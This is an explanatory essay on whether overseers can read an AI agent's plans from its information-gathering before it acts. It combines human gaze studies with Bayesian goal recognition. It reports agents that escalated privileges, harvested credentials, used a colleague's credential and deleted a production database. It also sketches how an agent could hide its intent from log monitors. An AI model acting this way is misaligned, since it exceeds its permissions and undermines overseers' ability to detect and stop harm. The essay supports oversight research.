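# Reading an agent's plans from where it looks before it acts

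## What counts as looking, and what it could tell an overseer

An agent that needs information to carry out a plan has to get it before acting. Anyone who can see where the agent looks may learn something about what it will do while there is still a chance to stop it. Psychologists have observed this in people, whose eyes usually reach an object before their hands do. Researchers can now ask whether looking also reveals the plans of robots that steer their own cameras, and of language models that work as software agents, opening files and running commands.

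*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test run in which an agent built on Gemini 3.5 Flash was asked to fix a bug in sqlparse, a Python library. The administrator account owned the source folder, so the system refused the agent's edits. A person in that position would ask for write access. The agent kept retrying, tried to make itself administrator, and tried to read protected passwords and keys, all without having changed a line of the library.

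To an overseer, the attempt to get the passwords looks like the first step in an unfinished plan to log in as someone else, since fixing a parser doesn't require a password. It could also be aimless searching by an agent that has run out of things to try.

An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to achieve a goal. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, treat it as a rule that takes the history so far and a goal and returns the next action. In the simplest case, a goal is a set of desirable states of the world, and the agent tries to bring about one of them. A plan is a sequence of actions that the agent expects to lead to such a state. One goal can have several plans. In an example from Richens and colleagues, a maintenance robot must either fix a faulty machine or find an engineer and report the fault. A robot that planned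 to make the repair would have reason to inspect the machine, while one that planned to report the fault would have reason to search the building for the engineer. Where an agent looks is evidence about its plan, and about its goal only through that plan.

Oversight means that someone or something watches the agent and is able to stop it. The overseer can be a program. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for the company's coding agent: a second model judges risky actions before they run, and after three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system halts the agent and calls a human. (If no human is on hand to ask, it ends the process.)

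### Three ways to look

Looking, in the sense used here, is any selection of information by an agent. It implies nothing about experience.

The most familiar way to look is to point a sensor. *Revisiting Active Perception* (2016) defines an active perceiver as an agent that "knows why it wishes to sense", then chooses what to perceive, and determines how, when and where to do it. An overseer wants to know why an agent is looking but can usually see only where it looks. In a robot with a job to do, the two are closely linked because the robot doesn't need to see everything. According to *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), active perception aims to resolve the uncertainty that is holding up a pending decision, rather than to cover as much of the room as possible. A robot that moves its camera to see behind a box probably has a decision to make about what is there. It may also nudge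 the box to learn what is in it, so looking can itself disturb the world a little.

Attention weights are a kind of looking that happens inside a neural network. The networks behind language models treat their input as a list of pieces, such as words or fragments of words, called tokens. For each piece the network computes two lists of numbers. One is a key, which describes the piece for purposes of matching. The other is a value, the content that the piece contributes if it matches. The network also computes a query, which describes what the current step of the computation needs. It then compares the query q with every key kᵢ and mixes the values vᵢ accordingly:

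aᵢ = softmax(q·kᵢ) = exp(q·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ)

output = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

The product q·kᵢ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, so it is large when query and key match. Softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. Suppose three pieces of input score 2, 1 and 0. Their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the output is the sum of their values, each multiplied by its weight. (Most networks also divide the scores by a constant before softmax, to keep the weights from concentrating on one piece.) A large model repeats this computation many times for each token it produces, in parallel and in successive layers. When a coding model is about to write the name of a variable, for example, one of these computations might put most of its weight on the line where the name first appeared.

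The weights only sort information already in the input, and nobody can see them without access to the network's internals.

A software agent can also look by making an information request, a step meant to obtain information and not to change anything. It might open a file, run a search, load a web page or request a measurement. *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra, 2026) draws nearly the same line between context actions, which mainly change what the agent has to go on, and task actions, which commit it to a result. The attempt to read the protected credentials was an information request. An overseer needs only the agent's log to see these requests, so they are the easiest kind of looking to monitor. But the log records only which file the agent opened. Only the attention weights could show which line of it mattered, and even they might not.

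### Why looking might give a plan away

In *Notes on Internal Objectives in Toy Models of Agents*, Colognese uses "internal target information" to mean whatever an agent uses internally to distinguish actions that lead to its target from actions that don't. Without this information, the agent could reach its target only by luck. Because the agent uses it to choose actions, the information exists before the outcome does. An overseer who could find and read it would know the agent's target before the agent reached it.

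His example is a thermostat in the form of a very small neural network. The input is the room's temperature T, and the target is T*. Two internal units compute

h₁ = max(0, T* − T) and h₂ = max(0, T − T*)

and the larger one wins: h₁ turns on the radiator, h₂ the air conditioning, and a tie goes to the radiator. With a target of 20 degrees and a room at 17, h₁ is 3 and h₂ is 0, so the heating comes on. The number 20 sits in the network's fixed parameters before the room has warmed by a single degree. Edit it, and the room ends up at a different temperature.

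Even this toy example shows how hard the reading could be. Colognese points out that the thermostat behaves exactly the same if the parameters going into the two units are scaled up and those coming out are scaled down to match. Doubling the first set changes the stored number from 20 to 40, so someone searching the network for a "20" would miss it.

So far nothing has looked at anything. But a target is not enough to act on. The thermostat also needs the room's temperature, and it has to get that from the room. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, put a limit on how far anything can get without such measurements. They compare a controller that acts blind with one that measures first, and they score both by how much uncertainty about the system they remove, counted in bits. Their theorem reads

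ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

where ΔH_closed is the uncertainty that the measuring controller removes, ΔH_open is the most that a blind one could remove, and I(X;C) is the number of bits that the measurement yields about the system's state. Each bit gathered buys at most one bit of extra control.

Their illustration amounts to a switch that is on or off, which the controller can flip or leave alone. If both positions are equally likely, a blind controller can't make either one more likely, because flipping the switch leaves the odds the same. A controller that has learned the position, which is one bit of information, can turn the switch off every time. The theorem implies that an agent that steers the world better than any blind agent could must have taken in information. Taking in information is an event with a time and a place, such as a camera turning or a line appearing in a log.

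To reveal the plan, a look must also depend on it, and there is reason to expect that it does. Dutta and colleagues state that an agent should look only if doing so lowers the expected loss from its final decision by more than the loss that looking adds. The loss from the decision depends on the goal. Suppose a robot needs a screwdriver that is equally likely to be in either of two drawers, and opening the wrong one wastes ten minutes. Guessing wastes five minutes on average, so a one-minute scan that would show which drawer to open is worthwhile. A robot that has come for the cup on the table gains nothing from the same scan. *Agents in the Large* (2026) makes the general point that, for software that runs over long periods, the task objective determines what the agent needs to know, and what it needs to sense can change as its activity changes.

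### Inside the agent is not the same as in view

Two thermostats could have different targets, one 18 degrees and the other 25. Both read only the room's temperature, with the same sort of thermometer, so an overseer can't tell them apart by watching them measure. In a room at 21 degrees, the first starts cooling and the second starts heating, but by then they have acted. Each had internal information about its target all along, as Colognese's argument requires, but the overseer couldn't learn the target from what the thermostat measured.

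An agent can hold information about its goal without revealing it by where it looks. A thermostat has no choice about where to look, so its looking reveals nothing about its target temperature. An agent that does choose where to look can still make the same choice for many different goals.

The other premise, that some information must come from the world, is also weaker than it sounds. Touchette and Lloyd note that their switch controller needs the measurement only because its moves are so gentle. With a move that forces the switch off whatever its position, it could act without measuring. Destructive actions often work this way. An agent can delete a database without knowing what is in it. Agents also already know a good deal from training or from their instructions, and they don't need to look that information up.

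An overseer could try to read the target directly from inside the network, for instance with probes, which are small classifiers trained on the network's internal activity. One reason to also study where the agent looks is that other people have to believe the result. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence that an AI is pursuing goals its makers did not want has to rest at least partly on what the AI does, though evidence from its internals could be enough if behaviour backs it up. A request for a password file is behaviour that anyone with the log can check, while attention weights are internals and, on this argument, would need support from behaviour before they convinced anybody.

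### What has to hold for a look to serve as a warning

Four conditions have to hold together.

The useful kind of looking is anticipatory attention, which means looking at something because a coming action will need it, before that action begins. Agents also look after they act, to check their work. In a run from *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, an agent uploaded a project to the code-hosting site GitLab and then opened the site to verify the list of files. That check gave no sign of what the agent would do next.

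The look also has to point to one goal, or at least rule some out. The password file is a weaker clue than it first seemed, because the same OSWorld agent had earlier printed the project's own credentials file and treated the contents as irrelevant. Harm did follow, since the project was uploaded with a secret key still in the code, but the cause was neglect, not a plan to use the credentials. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) describes a test with a stronger temptation. A user asks the agent to submit some code, the service rejects the agent's credential, and a colleague's valid one sits in a nearby file. Across three models, the agent used the colleague's credential in between 1 and 6 of every 100 runs. Those figures do not give the share of searching agents that misused what they found, because in some runs the agent never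 came across the colleague's credential. In another run the paper describes, an agent searched every credential store it could find, found only its own user's logins, reported that it was stuck, and told the user which commands to run later.

People who build these tests and safeguards disagree about how much looking should count. Lim and Neo instruct their judge that "Discovery is not use" and start counting when the agent applies or installs the credential. Chen and colleagues count a request to read protected credentials as unsafe even if the system refuses it. Anthropic takes a middle position. Its coding agent's built-in tools for reading and searching files run without any check because they cannot change anything, but a default rule blocks the agent from scanning credential stores for usable tokens. The rule matches an incident in the company's log, in which an agent hit a login error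 and began searching configuration files for other keys. Unchecked reads are now ordinary practice, since the company has turned this system on by default for several subscription plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

The warning also has to leave time to intervene. Lead time is the interval between the informative look and the action it predicts, measured in seconds for a hand or a robot arm and in tokens or steps for a language model. Which event ends the interval matters a great deal, because the start of an action, its completion and the moment when nobody can undo it may be far apart or nearly simultaneous. eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* reports a case where they were nearly simultaneous. Jer Crane, founder of the software company PocketOS, said that a coding agent on a routine job ran into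 a credential problem, found an access token in an unrelated file, and deleted the company's live database volume along with its backups. The agent had to look before it could do the damage, so in principle an overseer could have had a warning. But nine seconds is not long enough for a person to read an alert, understand it and stop the agent. An automatic overseer might be fast enough, if it had been checking what the agent read.

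Last, where an agent looks has to keep predicting what it will do, even after the agent has become familiar with its work or started hiding its plans. Decoupling is the loss of this link. It can happen innocently, because an agent that has worked on the same project for a month may remember where everything is and act without checking. It can also happen because the agent is hiding something. If it has reason to think somebody is watching its file requests, it can open the file it needs among fifty that it doesn't, or open it days early under cover of another task. It could be hard to tell from the log alone which of these has happened.

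## How human eyes run ahead of human hands

People see sharply only in the middle of their view. The fovea, the part of the retina that handles fine detail, covers about two degrees, roughly the width of a thumb at arm's length. Vision outside that area is blurrier, so a person can notice a kettle there but has to look directly at it to read the water level on its side. People move their eyes like this two or three times a second. A pause on one spot is called a fixation, and a jump between spots is called a saccade.

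To pick up a kettle, a person needs to know exactly where the handle is, so the eyes tend to reach it before the hand. Land (2006), in *Eye movements and the control of actions in everyday life*, dates the study of eye movements in active tasks such as cooking to the arrival of head-mounted eye trackers in the 1980s. Until then, psychologists had mostly recorded people doing things while sitting still, such as reading.

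### Making a cup of tea

In *The roles of vision and eye movements in the control of activities*, Land, Mennie and Rusted (1999) had three people make tea in a small university kitchen. Each wore a camera that recorded where they were looking to within about one degree, while a second camera filmed what they did. The participants had seen the kitchen once, but the researchers had since moved the kettle, the teapot and other items, so the participants had to do some searching. The researchers went through the videos frame by frame and divided the sessions into 137 units, each covering what a person did with one object.

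On average, the eyes jumped to an object 0.56 seconds before the first sign of a hand moving towards it. They moved on to the next object about 0.61 seconds before the hands had finished with the current one. Fewer than 5% of fixations landed on anything irrelevant to the tea.

The lead varied a lot around this average, though. For each of the three tea-makers, the standard deviation of the lead was larger than the mean (one had a mean of 0.43 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.57). A single look could come more than a second ahead of the hand, or barely ahead of it.

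In 42% of the units, the person also had to turn or walk, and the trunk started moving about 0.61 seconds before the eyes reached the object. Someone watching the whole body would have had more than a second's notice that the tea-maker was about to act, although a turning trunk presumably shows only which side of the kitchen they are heading for.

Land and colleagues sorted the fixations they could be sure about into four kinds. Some directed the hand to the spot it was about to touch, some guided two objects together (a lid onto a kettle), and some checked a quantity such as the water level. The rest located an object for later use. These locating looks are the most interesting for reading a plan, because they can come long before the action. One man making tea looked at the box of sweeteners twice and used it 68 seconds after the second look. But both looks came during a general search,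 so an observer would have had no reason to single out the sweeteners from everything else he saw.

In the same session, as the man was putting the lid on the full kettle, somebody pointed out that he was making tea for only one person. His body changed direction, his eyes went back to the water and his hand began taking off the lid, all within a tenth of a second of each other, so his eyes no longer had their half-second lead. It is only one event, but it suggests that the eyes may give no warning of an abrupt change of plan. In laboratory reaching tasks, the order can even reverse. *The hand leads the eyes when performing online movement corrections* reports that the hand goes first when people correct a reach already under way.

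### Half a second before what?

Gregori, Cognolato and colleagues (2019) found nearly the same number from far more data in *On the Visuomotor Behavior of Amputees and Able-Bodied People During Grasping*. Thirty able-bodied people sat or stood at a table and grasped household objects when a recorded voice told them to. Software located the objects and the arm in every frame of the video. Over 8,144 grasps, the hand reached the object a median of 561 milliseconds after the person first fixated on it, and the middle half of the times fell between 321 and 842 milliseconds. Fourteen amputees attempted the same grasps with their missing hand, and their eyes behaved in much the same way.

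The half-second in the tea study ends when the hand starts moving, while the one in the grasping study ends when the hand reaches the object. In Gregori's recordings, the arm started moving only about 130 milliseconds after the eyes and head did, roughly when the eyes reached the object. That would have left almost no time to stop the hand before it moved, but about half a second to stop it before it touched the object.

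People at a table moved much sooner after looking than people in a kitchen did. Gregori and colleagues attribute such discrepancies to differences between experiments, and these experiments differed in many ways. For example, the tea-makers worked at their own pace and had to find things around a room. *Coordinating Vision and Action* gives half a second as the typical lead in natural tasks, but reports that the timing of eyes and hands differed even between chores as similar as making tea and making a sandwich.

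People are more consistent in where they look than in when they look there. In the experiment shown in the Cognition & Action Lab's *eye hand coordination during object manipulation*, a person grasps a bar, steers it around an obstacle to press a switch, and puts it back. People look at each point of contact before it happens: the place where their fingers will close on the bar, then the switch, then the surface where the bar will come to rest. They often also look at the edge of the obstacle about half a second before the tip of the bar passes it, and look away as it goes by. They never look at their own hand, or at the bar while it is moving. Their eyes usually stay on each contact point until that step is finished or nearly so.

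### What practice changes

*Saccadic eye movements in a high-speed bimanual stacking task* (Foerster, Carbone and colleagues, 2011) found that people's eyes still led their hands after 14 consecutive days of training in speed stacking, a sport in which players build and collapse towers as fast as they can. If people look because they need information, practice ought to have weakened this habit. The lead did become shorter in absolute time, but the trials shortened even more, so it took up a larger share of each trial than before.

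What matters to an overseer is how far the eyes lead the hands in absolute time, and that lead was shorter. The pattern of looking remained stable, though. Participants kept fixating the same places in a similar order from day to day, and Foerster and colleagues conclude that long-term memory had come to steer their attention. Trained stackers even move their eyes ahead of their hands in the dark, when there is nothing to see. The simplest account of looking, that people look to find something out, doesn't easily explain this. But it helps an observer, because the eyes still lead the hands when the person no longer needs to look.

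Complete beginners show the opposite pattern. In the experiment behind the Cognition & Action Lab's *Eye-hand coordination during motor learning*, people learned an unfamiliar way of moving a cursor with their hands. At first their eyes chased the cursor. Later their eyes began to run ahead to the target but sometimes jumped back. Their eyes went straight to each new target before the cursor got there only after considerable practice. So the eyes' lead may have to develop before practice can shorten it. Martinez-Cedillo, Gavrila and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive load affects gaze dynamics during real-world tasks*, also found that the mental load of counting backwards changed how people used their eyes while making tea and sandwiches.

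### Predicting a sandwich order

Looking before acting only helps an observer who can predict the action from the gaze. Huang, Andrist and colleagues (2015), in *Using gaze patterns to predict task intent in collaboration*, seated pairs of strangers across a table with 23 toy sandwich ingredients on it. One played the customer and asked for 15 ingredients, one at a time and without pointing, while the other assembled the sandwich. Then they swapped roles. Both wore eye trackers, and the recordings gave the researchers 276 usable requests.

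For every ingredient the customer had looked at before a request, the researchers recorded four things: how many glances it got, how long the first glance lasted, how long all the glances lasted in total, and whether the customer had looked at it last. They trained a support vector machine (a standard method for learning to separate two classes from examples) to estimate from these how likely the customer was to request each ingredient. The ingredient it rated most likely was the right one 76% of the time. Random guessing would have been right between 4% and 11% of the time, depending on how many ingredients were left.

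But random guessing is a weak baseline. Always picking the ingredient that the customer had looked at last was right 65% of the time, so most of the predictive power came from the final look. The earlier glances added about 11 percentage points.

The correct predictions came an average of 1.83 seconds before the customer started to speak. Huang and colleagues measured this interval backwards, from the request to the last moment at which the prediction had changed. Someone watching live could not have known at that moment that it would not change again. When the program first settled on an ingredient, it gave right predictions only a slightly higher average probability than wrong ones, 0.36 compared with 0.28. By the time of the request, these averages had risen to 0.75 and 0.43.

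A more cautious version made a prediction only when some ingredient's probability passed 0.5. It made none for 29% of the requests and was right on 86% of the rest. The lead shrank to 1.42 seconds, which is probably closer to what someone could use in practice, though it comes from the same backwards measurement.

In 23 of the 62 episodes where the main version got it wrong, the tracker recorded no glance at the chosen ingredient before the request. The tracker may have missed one, or the customer may have decided during an earlier order and had no need to look again. In other episodes, the customer was wavering between two or more ingredients and looked at them about equally.

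Customers also had good reason to make themselves understood. Some looked at the ingredient, then at the worker, then back at the ingredient, more or less pointing with their eyes. An overseer can't count on that help, especially from someone trying to mislead.

### When a button does part of the work

Fuchs and Belardinelli (2021), in *Gaze-Based Intention Estimation for Shared Autonomy in Pick-and-Place Tasks*, wanted a robot to recognise what its human operator was about to do so that it could help. Operators used a hand-held controller to move a simulated gripper on a screen, pick up one of three cylinders, and set it down in one of three places. The three picks and three placements made six possible intentions. The study had only four participants, including the two authors, because the pandemic ruled out recruiting others.

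Their first model fitted a typical sequence of looks to each intention, then chose the intention whose sequence best matched the last second or so of gaze. It was right 75% to 78% of the time, and a version that learned picking and placing as two general patterns reached 88% to 90%. But both models also received a signal showing whether the operator was pressing the grasp button. An operator who is already holding a cylinder is not about to pick one up, so the button alone cuts six possibilities to three. Without it, accuracy fell to between 52% and 59%. That is still far better than the 17% expected from guessing among six, so gaze did carry information, but the 90% also depended on the button.

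Most of these predictions also came during the action. Fuchs and Belardinelli measured each pick or place from start to finish, and their first model made a confident prediction for about 77% of that time. Recognising an action a quarter of the way through is useful for a robot that has to finish the job smoothly, but an overseer who has to prevent the action would want to know sooner.

The operators spent considerable time watching the gripper, though people rarely watch their own hands. They couldn't feel whether the gripper had hold of the cylinder, so they had to look. Acting through a machine evidently shifts people's gaze from the next step back to the current one.

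### The Midas touch problem

People look at far more things than they touch, so a gaze-controlled device that acts on every look will grab whatever its user glances at. Designers of these devices call this the Midas touch problem, after the king who turned everything he touched to gold. The usual remedy is to make users signal on purpose, by staring or winking. In *MIDAS*, Festor, Shafti and colleagues (2022) tried instead to tell from natural eye movements whether a person meant to handle an object or only to look at it.

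Sixteen people sat at a table with a banana, a bottle, a bowl, a cup, a doughnut and an orange, and followed spoken instructions in 13,679 trials. In half the trials they inspected objects, for example to say whether the bottle or the bowl weighed more. In the other half they manipulated objects, for example by picking up the banana and putting it back. A neural network given the path of the eyes over time and the position of the target object distinguished the two kinds of trial with 91.9% accuracy. For people who were not in its training data, accuracy was about 91%.

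The network's output was either "inspect" or "manipulate", so guessing scores 50%. It did not predict which object the person would pick up. In almost half of the manipulation trials, participants only imagined picking something up, as instructed.

The timing is also less impressive than the headline figure. Accuracy was 65% after 0.6 seconds of eye movements and peaked at around 92% only with 3.3 seconds, counted from the end of the instruction. In Gregori's grasping study, people generally had a hand on the object well before 3.3 seconds had passed. Much of the eye-movement data in the manipulation trials may therefore have come from people already reaching for or holding the object, in which case the network was recognizing an action rather than predicting it.

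Another concern is that inspection trials had two named objects to compare and manipulation trials had one, so participants had more reason to move their eyes during inspection. Festor and colleagues checked for this by training models only on the distance between gaze and target, and judged the effect insignificant because those models did poorly. But the best of them was still right 77% of the time, well above 50%. Some of the 91.9% accuracy could well come from the difference between comparing two objects and attending to one.

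In the same study, a model based on where on the target people looked, but not in what order, scored only 53%. That model also ignored every look that missed the target, so its low score doesn't show how much order alone matters. The score is still encouraging, because it suggests that the network was not simply detecting which part of an object people look at before they grasp it.

Outside the laboratory, handling is also much rarer than looking. Suppose that 50 out of every 1,000 looks come before a touch, and that a detector correctly classifies 91.9% of the looks that do and 91.9% of those that don't. It would flag about 46 of the 50, but also about 77 of the other 950, so nearly two out of three flagged looks would be false alarms.

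### Acting without looking, attending without moving the eyes

The opposite failure occurs when someone acts without looking first. One of the tea-makers lifted the lid off the teapot while his eyes wandered around the room. He could do this by touch because he already had the pot in his other hand.

People can also attend to something without looking at it, such as a doorway while they face a colleague. Psychologists call this covert attention. In one version of the bar-and-switch experiment, participants had to keep their eyes on a small light while they moved the bar, relying on peripheral vision and memory. They did fairly well, but the bar hit the obstacle in 14% of trials, compared with none when they could look freely, and many said the task took a lot of concentration. People can therefore act without their gaze revealing what they are about to do, but this takes more effort and makes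 them less accurate, at least if they haven't practiced.

Attention may also be a step ahead of the eyes when people are free to move them. In *Very Slow Search and Reach*, people searched a set of objects for a target while moving a hand towards it. The hand seldom headed straight for the object they were looking at. It tended to drift towards places where they would look later, so an observer would have been wrong to assume that the hand follows the eyes.

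### From the eyes back to the task

These findings concern the next object or movement. Inferring the larger task is harder, and researchers have argued about it for years. In a book published in English in 1967, the Soviet psychologist Alfred Yarbus showed that viewers of the same picture moved their eyes differently depending on the question they were trying to answer. This does not guarantee that an observer can infer the task from eye movements, because several tasks can produce similar ones.

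In 2012 Michelle Greene, Tommy Liu and Jeremy Wolfe tried to infer from eye movements which of four tasks a viewer had been given, but their classifiers could not do it. In their 2014 reply, *Defending Yarbus*, Ali Borji and Laurent Itti reanalysed the same recordings with a different classifier and got the task right 34% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Fuchs and Belardinelli count that reply among several studies that recovered the task at better than chance. Festor and colleagues are more guarded, noting that researchers dispute whether such methods work outside very limited settings with still images. Both descriptions seem fair. Eye movements carry some information about the task, but 34% accuracy on a four-way choice is too low to justify stopping someone before they act.

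Fuchs and Belardinelli borrow a distinction from the philosopher Michael Bratman. A proximal intention is to do something now, such as grasping this cylinder. A distal intention is for the future and need not yet be tied to a time or place. The successful predictions with sandwiches and cylinders were of proximal intentions, a second or two ahead at best. A look at the kettle may well mean that a hand is on its way there, but it doesn't show whether the person wants tea, coffee or a hot-water bottle.

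The tea study gives a reason to expect this. Land and colleagues could clearly tell where one object-sized unit ended and the next began, because the eyes made a large jump. They found no comparable sign in the eyes or hands at the boundaries between bigger steps in the plan, such as finishing with the kettle and starting on the cups. Longer plans might be easier to read where the possible moves are few and known in advance, as in board games.

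Still, looking ahead seems related to having an organised plan. In *The eyes have it*, Forde, Rusted and colleagues recorded the eye movements of FK, a patient whose everyday actions had become badly disorganised, as he made a cup of tea. Many aspects of his eye movements were fairly normal, but unlike healthy volunteers, he never glanced ahead at the objects he was about to use, and he looked more often at objects unrelated to the task. A single case can't show whether the missing glances helped cause his disorganisation or resulted from it.

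## From a look to a ranked list of goals

Goal recognition means inferring which of several possible goals an agent has from what it has done so far. Since a look at the kettle fits several plans, the sensible output is a list of goals with a probability beside each. Bayes' theorem gives the rule for updating that list:

P(goal | looks, actions) ∝ P(looks | goal) × P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer calculates the right-hand side for every goal on the list, then divides each result by the total so that the probabilities sum to one. The prior, P(goal), is the probability of the goal before the agent did anything. The likelihood P(looks | goal) is the probability that an agent with that goal would look where this one looked, and the likelihood P(actions | goal) is the probability that it would act as this one did.

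Multiplying the probabilities of looks and actions assumes that the two are independent once the goal is fixed, which is convenient but often false. People usually look at a cup because they are about to reach for it, so the glance and the reach are partly the same evidence. An observer who multiplies their probabilities counts some of that evidence twice and becomes too confident.

Engineers use the rule anyway, because it is fast. Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, had 20 people steer a robot arm with a game controller to pick items out of a box. The system starts by assigning equal probability to six possible targets. It then repeatedly multiplies each target's probability by the likelihood of the operator's gaze and the likelihood of the direction of movement, and takes over more of the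 steering as its confidence grows. On average, it reached 90% confidence in a target after 2.6 seconds, while picking up an item took 4.4 seconds. That confidence is the system's own estimate and may not match how often it was right. Genua and colleagues have not yet compared the system with one that uses only movement, so it is unclear how much gaze contributed.

### Two looks, three goals

This example uses invented numbers to show how the rule works. A company asks a coding agent to repair a failing test. The overseer thinks the agent is almost certainly repairing the test, but sees some chance that it is changing how the software is deployed and a 1% chance that it is trying to take over another user's account. The agent opens a file of stored credentials, then lists the accounts with administrator rights.

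| | Repair the test | Change the deployment | Take over an account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Likelihood of opening the credentials file | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Probability after that look | 71% | 14% | 14% |
| Likelihood of listing the administrators | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Probability after both looks | 24% | 19% | 57% |

For the credentials file, multiplying priors by likelihoods gives 0.045, 0.009 and 0.009, which add up to 0.063. After this one look, the probability of a takeover is 0.009 divided by 0.063, or about 14%. That is about fourteen times its prior, though repairing the test is still five times as likely. Repeating the calculation for the list of administrators raises the probability of a takeover to 57%.

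The second step assumes the two looks are independent given the goal. If the agent's software always lists the administrators right after opening that file, the list adds no evidence and the probability that the goal is a takeover stays at 14%.

Now suppose that the agent would open the credentials file with probability 0.90 under each of the three goals. The products are 0.81, 0.081 and 0.009, and dividing each by their total gives the overseer's starting probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. The same happens if all three likelihoods are 0.001. However odd or alarming a look seems, it changes the probabilities only if it is more likely under some goals than others.

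What an agent doesn't look at is also evidence about its goals. If it could have opened the credentials file but didn't, the likelihoods in the table would lower the probability that its goal is a takeover from 1% to about 0.1%.

The answer depends heavily on numbers the overseer may be guessing. If honest repairs led to the credentials file 10% of the time instead of 5%, the probability of a takeover plan would be only 8% after one look and 46% after two. Even if 57% is right, an overseer who stops every such agent will be wrong 43 times in 100.

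### Actions that fit a cheap plan

Software can supply the likelihoods, at least for actions. A planner is a program that takes a starting state, a goal and a set of possible actions with their costs, and searches for a low-cost sequence of actions that reaches the goal. In 2010, Ramírez and Geffner showed in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* how to use ordinary planners to infer goals from actions.

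For each candidate goal G, the planner looks for two plans: the cheapest one that includes the observed actions O, and the cheapest one that doesn't. Call the cost of the plan with them minus the cost of the plan without them Δ. Then

P(O | G) / P(not O | G) = exp(−βΔ)

where β is a positive number that sets how strongly the agent prefers cheap plans. If the observed actions would be a detour on the way to G, Δ is large and G becomes less likely. If an agent pursuing G could avoid those actions only at some expense, Δ is negative and G becomes more likely.

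In their example, an agent crosses a grid of 11 by 11 cells towards one of six destinations, A to F. A straight step costs 1 and a diagonal step costs √2. After six steps, reaching A costs about 11.2 if the agent's path so far is part of the plan and about 8.1 if it isn't, so Δ is about 3.2. For C, Δ is only about 0.8. Setting β to 1 for illustration gives likelihoods of about 0.04 for A and 0.30 for C. If A and C started out equally likely, C is now more than seven times as likely as A.

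The agent in this example wanders, and its route is not the shortest way to any of the six goals. An earlier method by Ramírez and Geffner accepted only goals that a perfectly efficient agent could be pursuing, so it would have ruled out all six. The newer method instead lowers a goal's score when the route is an inefficient way to reach it, and by step 11 it ranks E, the true destination, well above the rest. It still needs the agent to be roughly efficient, which *Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026) describes as an assumption of rationality, under which actions that fit a near-optimal plan count as evidence for that plan's goal.

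One of Ramírez and Geffner's test problems resembles the one an overseer faces. A simulated hacker may be trying to break into, vandalise or steal from a set of servers, and the program has to tell apart about 15 possible combinations of attacks. When it was given a tenth of the hacker's actions, or roughly two from a plan of 18, the true goal was always among those it ranked as most likely, though on average 1.8 goals tied for first place. With three tenths of the actions, the average fell to 1.13. But the simulated hacker followed optimal plans, and the sample could include actions from late in the attack, so these results don't show how early a real attack could be recognised.

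The hacker can scan a server for openings, and the planner treats scanning like any other action. In general, though, the method doesn't explain why an agent would look at anything, because it assumes that the agent and the observer both already have complete information about the starting state.

### What a look is worth

As with the screwdriver and the two drawers, whether a look is worthwhile depends on the goal. The value of information is how much better an agent expects to do, by its own goal, if it learns a fact before choosing:

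value of information = E[best expected utility after the answer] − best expected utility now

Utility measures how good an outcome is by the agent's own goal, and E[...] is the average over the possible answers, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is. Suppose one of two doors is open, with equal probability, and choosing the open door has a utility of 10 while choosing the other has a utility of 0. An agent expects 5 if it has to choose now and 10 if it can check first, so the answer is worth 5. The answer is worth 0 to an agent that doesn't need to go through either door.

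The idea dates from the 1960s, and designers now build it into language-model agents. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, made agents that can question their users before acting. For each possible question, the agent imagines the answers, estimates how much they would improve its final choice, and subtracts a penalty for taking the user's time. It asks the question with the highest result if that result is positive, and otherwise it acts. In their tests, a correct guess at an animal was worth 1 and a correct medical diagnosis was worth 10, so the agent had reason to ask more before a diagnosis even if it was equally unsure. An observer can therefore learn something about what such an agent has at stake from the questions it asks.

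We can also identify worthless facts without numbers. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, which includes the agent's decision and its utility. If a fact has no connection to the utility beyond what the agent already observes, learning it can't help. In one example, a program predicts students' university grades. The program benefits from knowing which school a student went to, because that affects the quality of their education. Knowing a student's gender doesn't help, since gender affects nothing relevant in this imaginary university.

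An observer could draw one such diagram for each goal on the list and mark the looks that would be pointless for that goal. But a connection in the diagram shows only that a fact could be valuable, and the proof covers only agents that make a single decision.

The observer can turn values into likelihoods by assuming that agents usually, but not always, choose the looks that are worth most to them. *Integrating Neural and Symbolic Components in a Model of Pragmatic Question-Answering* (2025) describes a model of conversation by Hawkins and colleagues that treats questions in this way. A questioner with a decision to make favours questions that would help with it and are easy to ask. The person answering then infers the decision from the question.

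The same reasoning works for the doors. Suppose checking subtracts 1 from an agent's reward, giving it a net value of 4 if the agent needs a door and −1 if it doesn't. Not checking has a net value of 0. Suppose also the odds of checking are e raised to the net value of checking. An agent that needs a door then checks 98% of the time, and one that doesn't checks 27% of the time, so seeing an agent check multiplies the odds that it needs a door by about 3.7.

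The calculation uses the agent's beliefs, which the observer may not know. For example, an agent that remembers which door is open has no reason to check.

### Watching someone try to find something out

People seem to make this kind of inference without any formula. In *Seeing and understanding epistemic actions* (actions people take to learn something), Croom, Zhou and Firestone (2023) filmed volunteers shaking a closed box, in one round to judge how many objects it held and in another to judge the objects' shape. Other volunteers then watched silent videos of the same person in both rounds and tried to tell which round was which.

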